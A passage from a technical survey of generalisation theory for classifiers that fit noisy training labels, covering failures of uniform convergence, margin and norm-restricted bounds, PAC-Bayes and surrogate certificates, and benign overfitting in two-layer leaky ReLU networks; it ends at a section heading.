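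Their theorem holds for any ε > 0 and any δ below 1/4, provided p exceeds a constant times the larger of n log(n/δ) and n log(1/ε). With probability at least 1 − δ, training and test error then differ by at most ε, yet the tightest algorithm-dependent bound on that difference is at least 1 − ε.

The proof uses a "bad" data set S′. It keeps the signal coordinates and labels of the training set S but reverses the sign of every noise vector. On a point of S′, the memorised noise counts against the correct label, and the output multiplied by the label is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier trained on S therefore gets all of S′ wrong. For any choice of 𝒮, consider four conditions on a random training set S:

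- S belongs to 𝒮. This fails with probability at most δ, by the choice of 𝒮.
- S′ belongs to 𝒮. This also fails with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The classifier trained on S has a test error of at most ε. This fails with probability at most δ.
- That classifier misclassifies every point of S′. This fails with probability at most 2δ/3.

The four failure probabilities add up to less than 4δ, which is below 1, so some training set meets all four conditions. At δ = 0.05, at least 81% of training sets do. The classifier learned from such a set belongs to H, and S′ belongs to 𝒮. The classifier has test error at most ε and error 1 on S′, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

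S′ cannot be excluded, because the noise is symmetric. For any one classifier, S′ is so unusual that a fresh draw would almost never produce it. But the analyst can discard only one collection of samples, with total probability δ, and must use the same collection for every classifier in H. As S ranges over the likely training sets, S′ ranges over them too, so discarding every S′ would discard almost all of them.

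An even simpler learner from the same paper labels every input correctly except the n points −xᵢ, the mirror images of its training inputs. Its test error is zero, because a new input never lands exactly on one of those points. If the inputs are Gaussian, the mirrored set is as likely as the original, and the learner gets every point in it wrong, so the tightest bound equals 1.

The same argument applies to the minimum-norm interpolator in the running example, including on the points with flipped labels. Reversing the noise turns xᵢ into 2yᵢμ − xᵢ. The output on the new point, multiplied by the recorded label, is 2tᵢs − 1, where tᵢ is +1 for an intact label and −1 for a flipped one. At ‖μ‖² = 36 this is −0.58 for correctly labelled points and −1.42 for flipped ones, so the interpolator misclassifies all 100 new points and the two-sided gap is about 0.89. The construction stops working when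 s exceeds one half, which happens at ‖μ‖² of about 167, because the signal then outweighs the reversed noise on the correctly labelled points.

The explicit constants in Nagarajan and Kolter's proof are loose. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 1.1 million noise coordinates, although the classifier already misclassifies S′ at p = 10,000.

One could instead delete the noise weights from the trained classifier, leaving a classifier with very few parameters, a small test error and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this would not explain why the original classifier does well, and their theorem rules out extending the guarantee to it in this example. They show that bounds also fail when they assign each classifier its own value instead of one value for the whole class.

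### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter first trained fully connected networks, five layers deep with 1,024 units per layer, on training sets of different sizes from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They used one example per update and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the output for the correct digit minus the largest other output. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images.

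As the training set size n increased, the test error fell, but two quantities that appear in many published bounds for neural networks grew. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (each the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector) grew about in proportion to n. Two leading bounds that contain these quantities grew like n^0.68. A fourfold increase in the training set would cut the test error by about 45% and multiply these bounds by about 2.6.

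A bound that is too large by a constant factor can still track how the error changes, but these bounds did not, and how badly they failed depended on the training settings. With 32 examples per update, the bounds shrank like n^(−0.23) while the test error shrank like n^(−0.44). With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were nearly flat. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches raised the bounds about a hundredfold while slightly lowering the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the extra noise in small-batch updates ends up in the weights and, like the memorised noise in the linear example, enlarges the norms without hurting predictions.

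Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a trained network could fail in the way the linear classifier does, using data with no separate noise coordinates. The two classes lie on origin-centred spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, for n between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then built a bad data set by moving each training point straight out or in to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label. Because each class is uniform over its sphere, this set has the same distribution as the training set. The network misclassified all of it, even at the largest sample size. In two-dimensional slices, the boundary between the classes bulged around each training point far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. Near new points, it mostly stayed between the two spheres.

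The result of the experiment depends on its settings. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the bad set perfectly. When there were too many training points for the network's size, it no longer misclassified the whole bad set. Nagarajan and Kolter still conjecture that large networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated close to the training points. They have a proof for one other model, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights, where the dimension need only grow like log n.

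### Objections and replies

The sharpest criticism of the theorem, from *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020), is that to guarantee accuracy, uniform convergence only needs to bound how far the test error can exceed the training error. This one-sided bound rules out a bad classifier that happens to do well on the training set. On S′, a good classifier does badly, so its error on that sample overstates its test error, which a one-sided bound allows.

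Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this restriction. They reply that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions, and they extend the result to a family of bounds that researchers usually present as one-sided. The restriction still limits what the theorem proves. In the linear example, H could be chosen to contain only classifiers with test error below ε, and a purely one-sided bound would then be tiny. But choosing H that way requires already knowing that the learned classifiers are accurate, which is what the bound is supposed to establish.

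They also concede that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, but reply that the puzzle is about networks that generalise without it. The concession matters less for the two-cluster model, where even the strongest penalty on ‖w‖² leaves S′ entirely misclassified. This is because the classifier in their linear example is the averaging classifier, which is also the limit of ridge regression under an infinite penalty.

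In classical theory, a binary classification problem is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds. This equivalence concerns learners that must succeed on every possible distribution, and an algorithm can do well on one distribution, such as two Gaussian clusters, without succeeding on all of them.

### Bounds that see only the learned model

Bartlett and Long studied valid upper bounds on the test error, however derived, to find out which tools could certify good accuracy. They considered minimum-norm interpolation in linear regression, with real-valued labels and squared-error loss. The bound may be any function of the learned model, the sample size and δ, provided that it holds for a broad set of distributions without heavy tails. It must also grow by at most a constant factor when the sample size increases up to twofold.

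For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the interpolator's excess error is at most a constant times 1/√n. Yet for most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two settings that produce the same learned models. In the first, inputs come from a continuous Gaussian in about n² dimensions, so a test input never repeats a training input. In the second, all training and test inputs come from a fixed pool of 2n inputs drawn in advance from that Gaussian. The learner makes about 1.4n draws from the pool, which on average cover n different inputs, and about 35% of the pool is drawn exactly once. At each of these inputs the interpolator repeats a single noisy label, so its expected squared error there is twice that of the best predictor. Its excess error in the second setting therefore stays above a positive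 constant.

Once repeated inputs are merged and their labels averaged, training sets from the pool have the same distribution as training sets from the continuous world with label noise adjusted to match, so the learned models do too. A valid bound must usually be large in the pool world. Because it depends only on the model and the sample size, it must usually be large in the continuous world as well, even though the interpolator predicts well there.

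This shows that making a bound one-sided does not avoid the problem, for a wide family of bounds. But the theorem covers regression, not classification, and it applies only to bounds that must hold for distributions confined to a finite pool of inputs. A bound that assumes Gaussian inputs does not have to cover that case.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a generalisation bound can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test error for every algorithm and every distribution. They let the bound depend on the full training set as well as the learned classifier. The title is a reply to an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, which tested more than a dozen measures and found none uniformly tight.

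The central argument uses a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, where d is the class's VC dimension. The true labelling is drawn at random, and the learner gets n ≤ d/2 labelled examples. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it, so its error is 0. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the examples, so it is wrong on about half of the inputs it has not seen. An estimator that uses only the training set and the returned classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so its estimate must be off by at least about (d − n)/(4d) in one of them.

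Linear classifiers through the origin in p dimensions have VC dimension p. With n = 100 and p = 10,000, no estimator of this kind is guaranteed to come within about 0.25 of the true error for every algorithm and distribution. This limit does not imply that any particular bound is loose on two-cluster data.

Knowing the algorithm helps only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain sets of functions well in an overparameterised setting, no method can estimate its test error accurately on all distributions. In one example with eleven possible labels, estimates are off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. Gastpar and colleagues describe the two earlier papers as covering only bounds based on uniform convergence, although Bartlett and Long's theorem applies to any bound, however one derives it. They also acknowledge that others may not think a bound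 needs to be tight on all distributions, since anyone can check whether it is tight for a given trained model.

After the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, researchers tried to explain deep networks with complexity measures computed from their trained weights. In 2026, some researchers describe Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as the end of that programme. This is fair for the norm-based bounds in the MNIST experiment, but the theorem covers only two-sided uniform convergence in examples where a mirrored training set is as likely as the original. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating, for every bound on overparameterised models, the distributions or algorithms for which it is tight. The error bounds that Cao and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues proved for the two-cluster model already meet this recommendation, because they assume the two clusters and depend on the signal.

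## Bounds that do work, and what they assume

Two kinds of guarantee give useful numbers for classifiers that fit every training label. The first is a theorem that assumes how the data arise, for example from two Gaussian clusters, and bounds the test error in terms of n, p, η and ‖μ‖. The second is a certificate, a bound that anyone can compute from a dataset and a trained model. It assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one source.

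### A bound from the noise variance alone

Hashimoto and colleagues start from an inequality that holds for any weight vector w with ⟨w,μ⟩ > 0, whether or not it interpolates. When the noise has variance 1 in every direction, it reads

test error ≤ η + ((1 − η)/2) r², where r = ‖w‖/⟨w,μ⟩.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. The classifier picks the wrong cluster when y⟨w,z⟩ falls below −⟨w,μ⟩. Since y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, this happens half as often as |⟨w,z⟩| exceeds ⟨w,μ⟩. Applied to ⟨w,z⟩², Markov's inequality bounds the probability that |⟨w,z⟩| exceeds ⟨w,μ⟩ by the average of ⟨w,z⟩² divided by ⟨w,μ⟩², which is r². Flipped labels add at most η to the error rate.

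The argument uses only the variance of the noise, so it still holds when the noise has heavy tails. Gaussian noise gives a sharper bound, because Φ(−1/r) is at most ½exp(−1/(2r²)). The table compares the two bounds in the running example, using the leading-order value of r.

| Signal ‖μ‖² | r² | Bound from variance | Bound for Gaussian noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 71 | 0.499 | 0.475 |
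| 10 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.281 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The variance bound is vacuous until ‖μ‖² reaches about 9.4, and it guarantees better accuracy than random guessing only above about 15. The threshold for benign overfitting, √(p/n), is 10 here, so the bound becomes informative somewhat above that threshold.

A complete guarantee also requires proving that r is small. Hashimoto and colleagues prove this under explicit conditions that the running example falls far short of. For n = 100 and η = 0.1, they require ‖μ‖ to be at least about 220 and p to be about 16 million. The classifier does well at much smaller values, but the theorem does not cover them.

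### Classifiers close to the maximum margin

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly, so a theorem about the exact maximum-margin classifier does not quite cover the classifier that training produces. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, prove a guarantee for every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum.

Their linear setting is a variant of the two-cluster model with clean labels. The centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, and the noise is perpendicular to μ with a fixed length of about σ√d, where d is the dimension. Measuring lengths in units of σ gives ‖μ‖ = 1/σ and p = d. Their signal-to-noise parameter n/(dσ²) then equals the signal ratio κ = n‖μ‖²/p.

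To see why a near-maximal margin is enough, take w of length 1, so that the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Suppose again that the training noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another and to μ. If w points along μ, the margin is ‖μ‖. If w ignores μ and points along Σ yᵢzᵢ, the margin is √(p/n). For a mixture at angle θ to μ, it is

‖μ‖cos θ + √(p/n) sin θ,

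and no other weight vector at that angle does better. The largest value is √(‖μ‖² + p/n), where tan θ = 1/√κ. The best margin therefore always uses some signal, even when the noise alone provides a larger margin than the signal alone.

In the running example at ‖μ‖² = 36, the signal alone gives a margin of 6, the noise alone gives 10, and the best combination of the two gives 11.7, at an angle of 59° to μ. The best margin at an angle θ to μ is 11.7 cos(θ − 59°), so a classifier with a nearly maximal margin must lie close to 59° from μ. The next table gives the worst test error, with clean labels, among classifiers that reach a given share of the maximum margin.

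| Share of the maximum margin | Worst test error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.010 |
| 95% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 86% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.998 |

At 86% of the maximum margin, the worst classifier does not use the signal. Below 86%, w can point away from μ and still separate the training set, because the memorised noise adds more to the margin than the reversed signal subtracts. A classifier with half the maximum margin can therefore be wrong on almost every new input.

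The theorem of Glasgow and colleagues makes this rigorous. If κ lies between two positive constants and p exceeds a constant multiple of n, then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−n) every classifier within a small constant fraction of the maximum margin has a test error of at most

exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(36p)) + exp(−n/8).

The exponent has the same form as in Wang and Thrampoulidis's results for clean labels. Those results need p of order n log n, but the theorem by Glasgow and colleagues also covers p proportional to n, where the maximum-margin classifier can differ from the minimum-norm interpolator.

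The constant 36 makes the bound weak in the running example. The bound is 0.97 at ‖μ‖² = 10 and 0.70 at 36, falls below one half near 50, and reaches 0.06 at 100. The theorem also does not specify the required ratio p/n, so these values only illustrate how the bound scales.

### Why one-sided and margin bounds fail when κ is below 1

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out only two-sided bounds. Glasgow and colleagues also rule out one-sided bounds, under a slightly stronger assumption. Whoever designs the bound does not know the direction of μ, so the class of classifiers must contain both what the algorithm learns when the positive cluster is centred at μ and what it learns when that cluster is centred at −μ.

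Reversing the signal part of every input in a training set S, while keeping the noise and labels, gives a typical training set T from the distribution with the centres swapped. On each point of T, the minimum-norm interpolator trained on T has an output of 1 in the direction of the label. The signal contributes s = κ/(1 + κ) of this and the memorised noise contributes 1 − s. On the matching point of S, the noise contribution is the same but the signal contribution changes sign, so the output in the direction of the label is 1 − 2s, which is positive whenever κ is below 1.

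The classifier trained on T therefore has zero training error on S but misclassifies nearly every new input from the distribution that produced S. The class must contain classifiers like this one, so a one-sided bound over the class has to be close to 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter reversed the noise and obtained an accurate classifier that fails on an unlucky sample. Reversing the signal instead gives a bad classifier that classifies a typical sample perfectly, which is the failure a generalisation bound is meant to rule out.

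The same classifier shows that bounds proportional to an inverse power of the margin are loose for the maximum-margin classifier. The first classifier's margin on S is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) times the maximum, or 47% of it at ‖μ‖² = 36, and its test error is 0.999. A valid bound proportional to 1/margin must be at least 0.999 for that classifier, so it must be at least about 0.47 for the maximum-margin classifier. For a bound proportional to 1/margin², the minimum is about 0.22. The maximum-margin classifier's actual error with clean labels is 0.001.

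With clean labels, the classifier therefore predicts well over a range of signals where uniform convergence cannot prove that it does. The range starts where ‖μ‖² is well above √(p/n) and ends at p/n. In the running example, √(p/n) is 10 and p/n is 100, so ‖μ‖² = 36 is in the range. Above 100 this obstruction disappears, but the standard margin bound falls below 1 only at about 310.

Glasgow and colleagues do not consider flipped labels, but the leading-order calculation extends their argument to them. With flips, the classifier trained on T fits all of S, including its wrong labels, as long as s is below one half. This is the same limit as for reversed noise, and at η = 0.1 it corresponds to ‖μ‖² of about 167. Since s is always below 1 − 2η, the condition holds for any ‖μ‖² if a quarter or more of the labels are wrong.

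### The same argument for a two-layer network

Glasgow and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The inputs form four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. The labels are again clean, with +1 for the two clusters on the μ₁ axis and −1 for the two on the μ₂ axis. This is called an XOR problem because opposite corners of a square share a label, as in the logical "exclusive or".

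The classifier is a two-layer network with trainable first-layer weights and fixed second-layer weights of +1 or −1. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, t)^h, where t is the weighted sum of its inputs and h is a number between 1 and 2. Setting h = 1 gives the ReLU activation.

Define κ as before, with ‖μ‖ now the length of μ₁ and μ₂. Uniform convergence fails for κ below 4. This limit is four times the linear one, and each cluster holds only a quarter of the training points. Good prediction requires κ to exceed a lower threshold, and the equation that Glasgow and colleagues give for it simplifies to

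κ = 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4.

For h = 1.5 the threshold is about 1.04, so networks with κ between 1.04 and 4 generalise although uniform convergence cannot show it. Above the threshold, every network close enough to the maximum margin has a test error of at most exp(−‖μ‖²/c) for some constant c, again provided that p is at least a constant multiple of n. Below the threshold, some network with a nearly maximal margin has a test error of exactly one half.

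For h = 1 the threshold is 4 and there is no gap. In a network, the signal solution and the memorising solution partly cancel when added together, and combining them helps only if the activation curves upwards. The theorem also lacks a step that the linear case has, because gradient descent on a network may not find a solution near the maximum margin.

### Replacing the classifier, or restricting the class

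Another way round the obstacle is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate for the learned model. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bound the surrogate's error this way and bound the difference between the surrogate and the learned model separately. According to Glasgow and colleagues, this approach yields guarantees in a linear setting and in one other high-dimensional problem.

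Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, keep the original model and restrict the class to weight vectors of small norm that fit the training set exactly. They study linear regression with noisy real-valued labels and squared error. A fixed number of input coordinates carry the signal, and a very large number of "junk" coordinates carry weak noise. The minimum-norm interpolator is benign in this setting because its error tends to the variance v of the label noise, the best possible value.

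Uniform convergence over all vectors with norm at most the interpolator's gives a bound that grows without limit. Restricting the class to what the algorithm typically outputs still leaves a two-sided gap of at least 3v between training and test error. If we flip the signs of the training set's junk coordinates, as Nagarajan and Kolter did with the noise, the interpolator misses the original labels by twice their noise. Its squared error on the flipped set is then 4v, while its test error is v.

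If the class contains only interpolators of length at most α times the minimum, the largest test error in it tends to α²v. Setting α = 1 proves that the minimum-norm interpolator is benign, and an interpolator 10% longer has an error of at most 1.21v in the limit. The formula holds because extra length raises the error most in the direction that the training set covers least. As the uncovered variance in that direction shrinks, the squared length of the interpolator grows, and their product stays at v. Zhou and colleagues conclude that low norm and exact fit guarantee good prediction only in combination.

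The two-cluster model is less forgiving. At ‖μ‖² = 36 in the running example, the leading-order formulas give the following worst cases among interpolators:

| Length relative to the minimum | Worst test error, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.108 |
| 1.01 | 0.15 |
| 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 1.10 | 0.50 |

An interpolator only 10% longer than the minimum can ignore the signal entirely. The regression setting, however, resembles a two-cluster problem with large κ, where ignoring the signal requires a much longer interpolator. At ‖μ‖² = 1,000, an interpolator would have to be 55% longer than the minimum to ignore the signal, and one that is 10% longer still has an error of about 0.100.

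Koehler and colleagues (2021) also bound the error of all low-norm interpolators in linear regression. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, measure how far such bounds exceed the true error. Their model is a two-layer network with random, untrained first-layer weights, fitted by regression. In the infinite-width limit, they compare the classical bound, the bound restricted to interpolators, and the true error as n grows relative to the input dimension.

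With noisy labels, the classical bound grows like the square root of that ratio, while the restricted bound and the true error stay constant. But the interpolator's excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and the excess in the restricted bound does not shrink. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues allow vectors somewhat longer than the minimum, which by the formula of Zhou and colleagues would add a fixed amount of excess error. With clean labels, quadrupling the data halves the classical bound, divides the restricted bound by four and divides the true error by sixteen. The restricted bound is informative in both cases, but it understates the benefit of more data.

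### Counting the bits needed to memorise

Another argument bounds test error using a limit on how much information the classifier can hold. If a fixed classifier has test error e, the chance that it fits n random examples is (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose the learned classifier must come from a set of at most 2^B classifiers, and this set is fixed before seeing the data. Then the chance that any classifier in the set with error e or more fits all n examples is at most 2^B(1 − e)ⁿ. So a learned classifier that fits the training set usually has −log₂(1 − e) no larger than about B/n, where e is its test error.

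*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for deep networks whose weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. A small "teacher" network sets the true labels, and a share η of them are flipped. The learner returns the network with the fewest weights that fits every label, including the flipped ones.

The central step is to show that memorising the flipped labels takes few weights. Listing which of n labels are wrong takes about nH(η) bits, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η), or 47 bits for n = 100 and η = 0.1. Harel and colleagues construct a network that stores the flips in about that many binary weights, and add it to a copy of the teacher. The smallest interpolating network is no larger than this combined network, so for large n its test error is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(η)), which is 0.28 at η = 0.1.

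This bound allows the flips to depend on the input. If the flips are independent of the input, the error tends to 2η(1 − η), which is 0.18 when η = 0.1, the same as for the one-nearest-neighbour rule with well-separated clusters. Upper and lower bounds establish that the overfitting is tempered.

The result extends to networks drawn at random from all those of a given size that fit the training set, which can have many more weights than training examples. Each unit has a setting that switches it off whatever the values of its many weights, so each spare unit adds only a little to the error bound. The bound therefore grows with the number of units, not the number of weights.

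The assumptions exclude the running example because the number of examples must be well above the square of the input dimension, whereas benign overfitting theorems for two clusters require roughly the reverse. The networks must also have at least 16 layers, and Harel and colleagues describe the required width as possibly impractical for real datasets. The results do not involve gradient descent, so they do not explain what ordinary training does.

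### Certificates for real networks

A certificate must hold without assuming that the data come from two clusters or a teacher network. Applying two standard methods, sample compression and PAC-Bayes, to the running example shows how much looser the bounds are without such assumptions.

Sample compression applies when the learned classifier depends on only some of the training points. The remaining points then act almost like held-out data. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on its support vectors, but in the running example all 100 training points are support vectors, so none remain to test on.

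PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised classifiers. One fixes a "prior" distribution over classifiers before seeing the data and then a "posterior" distribution afterwards. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where both averages are over classifiers drawn from the posterior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

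For a linear classifier, the prior can be a Gaussian over the weights centred on zero, and the posterior the same Gaussian centred on w. Wider noise in the weights makes the KL term smaller but worsens the fit to the training data. At ‖μ‖² = 36, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the best width gives a bound of about 0.59, compared with 0.61 for random labels. With that much noise in its weights, the classifier has a test error of about 0.47, which is close to guessing.

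Certificates for networks improve on this mainly by carefully choosing the prior or a simpler model. Dziugaite and Roy popularised PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised neural networks in 2017. The early bounds covered only the randomised or otherwise modified network, and Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree* that the same is true of most bounds since.

Bazinet and colleagues certify an unmodified network by the surrogate route. They train a second network that is easy to certify, then compare the two networks' predictions on examples that neither has seen in training. Wherever the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so

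error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

An existing bound covers the first term. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit on the second from a count of disagreements, which requires no labels. The table lists the resulting certificates, which hold with 99% confidence, for a small image network on MNIST and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
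|---|---|---|
| Bound from the norms of the weights | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Bound from a partition of the input space | 87% | 91% |
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate with few, compressed adjustments | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Randomised surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

The tightest certificates come from the surrogate that Bazinet and colleagues train on a random part of the data and can test on the rest, which is essentially a held-out test. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also rely on a data split, since they start from a network trained on 20% of the MNIST data or at least half of the CIFAR-10 data. On CIFAR-10 the compressed surrogate then improved little, if at all, because every adjustment made its bound larger.

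The sum in the inequality also counts an example twice when the surrogate is wrong and the network is right, once as an error of the surrogate and once as a disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the randomised surrogate had an error of 11.33% and a certificate of 14.04%. Adding the disagreement term doubled the total, even though the network was more accurate than its surrogate.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified error rates below 50%, the level of guessing, for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify product reviews as positive or negative. The method can compare two models even when neither has a useful bound of its own. When these models were compressed to 4 bits per weight, the certified change in error was about 2 percentage points.

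Other recent certificates use no held-out data and are looser. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* says that, as of 2025, the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks are significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) places the distributions over data instead of weights, so the number of parameters does not appear in the bound. On MNIST, this bound certifies errors of 8.8% to 9.4% for deep convolutional networks whose measured errors are 0.8% to 1.0%. The classical bound over weights is vacuous for networks with about 100,000 or more parameters.

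Large language models have so many weights that researchers often bound the generalisation error of a smaller choice instead. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) does this for the choice of a prompt for a fixed model. There are so many possible prompts that the bound is still vacuous when examples are few, unless the prior favours plausible prompts. The choice of PAC-Bayes formula matters less than the prior. For language models that judge the safety of text, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) reports that several standard formulas give bounds that are looser than the tightest one by 0.015 to 0.07 on average.

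The certificates of Bazinet and colleagues are tight partly because they do not include the complexity of the certified network. For the same reason, they cannot explain how that network fits wrong labels without harm. Two networks that make the same predictions on the comparison data receive the same certificate, even if one has memorised thousands of false labels and the other none.

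## Neural networks trained on clustered data

For a linear classifier, one angle determines the test error, and gradient descent leads to a solution with a known form. Neither is true of a neural network, because its output is not a linear function of the input and its loss can have many minima. The result of training therefore depends on the path the weights take. Theorists either follow the weights step by step or study the conditions that the end point of training must satisfy. Nearly all their theorems cover two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the first layer, and assume far more input dimensions than training points, so that the noise vectors of different points are nearly perpendicular.

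### Two clusters and a leaky network

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, took the two-cluster model and replaced the linear classifier with a network of m hidden units,

f(x) = Σ ±(1/√m) φ(⟨wⱼ,x⟩).

The signs are chosen at random and stay fixed while gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the weight vectors wⱼ. The activation φ is a leaky ReLU with a smoothed corner, with slope 1 for clearly positive inputs and a smaller slope b > 0 for clearly negative ones. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, as long as the corrupted fraction stays below a small constant.

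The theorem needs p to be at least of order n² log n and of order n‖μ‖², and ‖μ‖² to be at least of order log n. With small enough steps and starting weights, the network then fits every training label, and its test error is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp))

for some constant C. This is the rate that Wang and Thrampoulidis proved for linear classifiers with flipped labels, and no method can beat it by more than a constant in the exponent. The result holds for any width, even a single hidden unit. The running example lies outside the theorem, because n² log n is about 46,000 for n = 100.

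The proof tracks how much each training point contributes to the gradient. Point i enters with weight gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(ỹᵢf(xᵢ))), which is close to 1 for a badly fitted point and close to 0 for a well-fitted one. If a new input x comes from cluster y, one step of size α changes yf(x) by about

(α/n) Σ gᵢξᵢ · ỹᵢy⟨xᵢ,x⟩,

where each ξᵢ lies between b² and 1. The inner product ỹᵢy⟨xᵢ,x⟩ averages about ‖μ‖² if label i is intact and −‖μ‖² if it is wrong. The correct labels therefore win if the weights gᵢ are of similar size. The danger is that mislabelled points are harder to fit, keep large weights and come to dominate the sum.

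In high dimension, the weights gᵢ on the training points stay balanced. A gradient step raises the margin of training point i mainly through that point's own noise, by an amount proportional to gᵢp/n, so a point with a smaller margin gains faster than the rest. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett show that the ratio between any two of these weights starts to shrink once it passes a certain constant, so it stays bounded throughout training. Chatterji and Long had used the same idea for linear classifiers. With balanced weights, the average output on new inputs from the right cluster, divided by the norm of the network's weights, is at least a constant times ‖μ‖²√(n/p). This matches the value of 1/r for the minimum-norm interpolator when κ is small.

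Many earlier analyses assumed that the weights barely move during training, so the network behaves like a linear model on transformed inputs. Here a single step can move the weights much farther than their original length, by a distance of order b‖μ‖ times that length.

### Why the learned boundary is a flat plane

The best classifier for two opposite clusters is linear. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a trained leaky ReLU network can also end up with an exactly linear boundary. The activation is not smoothed, so doubling the weights doubles the output. For such networks, gradient descent with vanishingly small steps converges in direction to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest-norm weights with ỹᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training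 point. These first-order optimality conditions guarantee the maximum margin for a linear classifier, but not for a network.

The conditions still determine the form of the weights. There are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, one for each training point and shared by all hidden units, such that

wⱼ = ±(1/√m) Σ λᵢỹᵢφ′ᵢⱼxᵢ.

Here φ′ᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j receives a positive input from point i and b if it receives a negative one. When the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, ⟨wⱼ,xᵢ⟩ comes almost entirely from the term with xᵢ itself. Units with a positive outer sign are then active on exactly the points labelled +1, and all of them share one weight vector v. Units with a negative outer sign are active on exactly the points labelled −1 and share a vector u. With equally many units of each sign, the output is proportional to φ(⟨v,x⟩) − φ(⟨u,x⟩). Since φ is strictly increasing, this has the same sign as ⟨v −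 u,x⟩, and

v − u = ((1 + b)/√m) Σ λᵢỹᵢxᵢ.

The network therefore predicts like a linear classifier whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the labelled inputs. If the inputs were exactly perpendicular and equally long, all the multipliers λᵢ would be equal and the network would make the same predictions as the averaging classifier. For nearly perpendicular inputs, Frei, Vardi and colleagues prove only that the largest multiplier is at most about 1/b² times the smallest. Since the points with flipped labels might have the largest multipliers, the guarantee holds only for flip rates up to 0.49b², which is 12% at b = 0.5 and 0.5% at b = 0.1. The corresponding limit for linear classifiers is 49%.

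The argument requires training inputs to be nearly perpendicular, with the largest cosine between any two below about b³/(3n), or 0.0004 for b = 0.5 and n = 100. Gaussian noise vectors meet this condition at roughly 90 million dimensions. The published theorem covers several nearly perpendicular clusters, each with its own label. Frei, Vardi and colleagues state that a small change to the proof extends it to two opposite clusters.

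### Hinge loss and labels the network never fits

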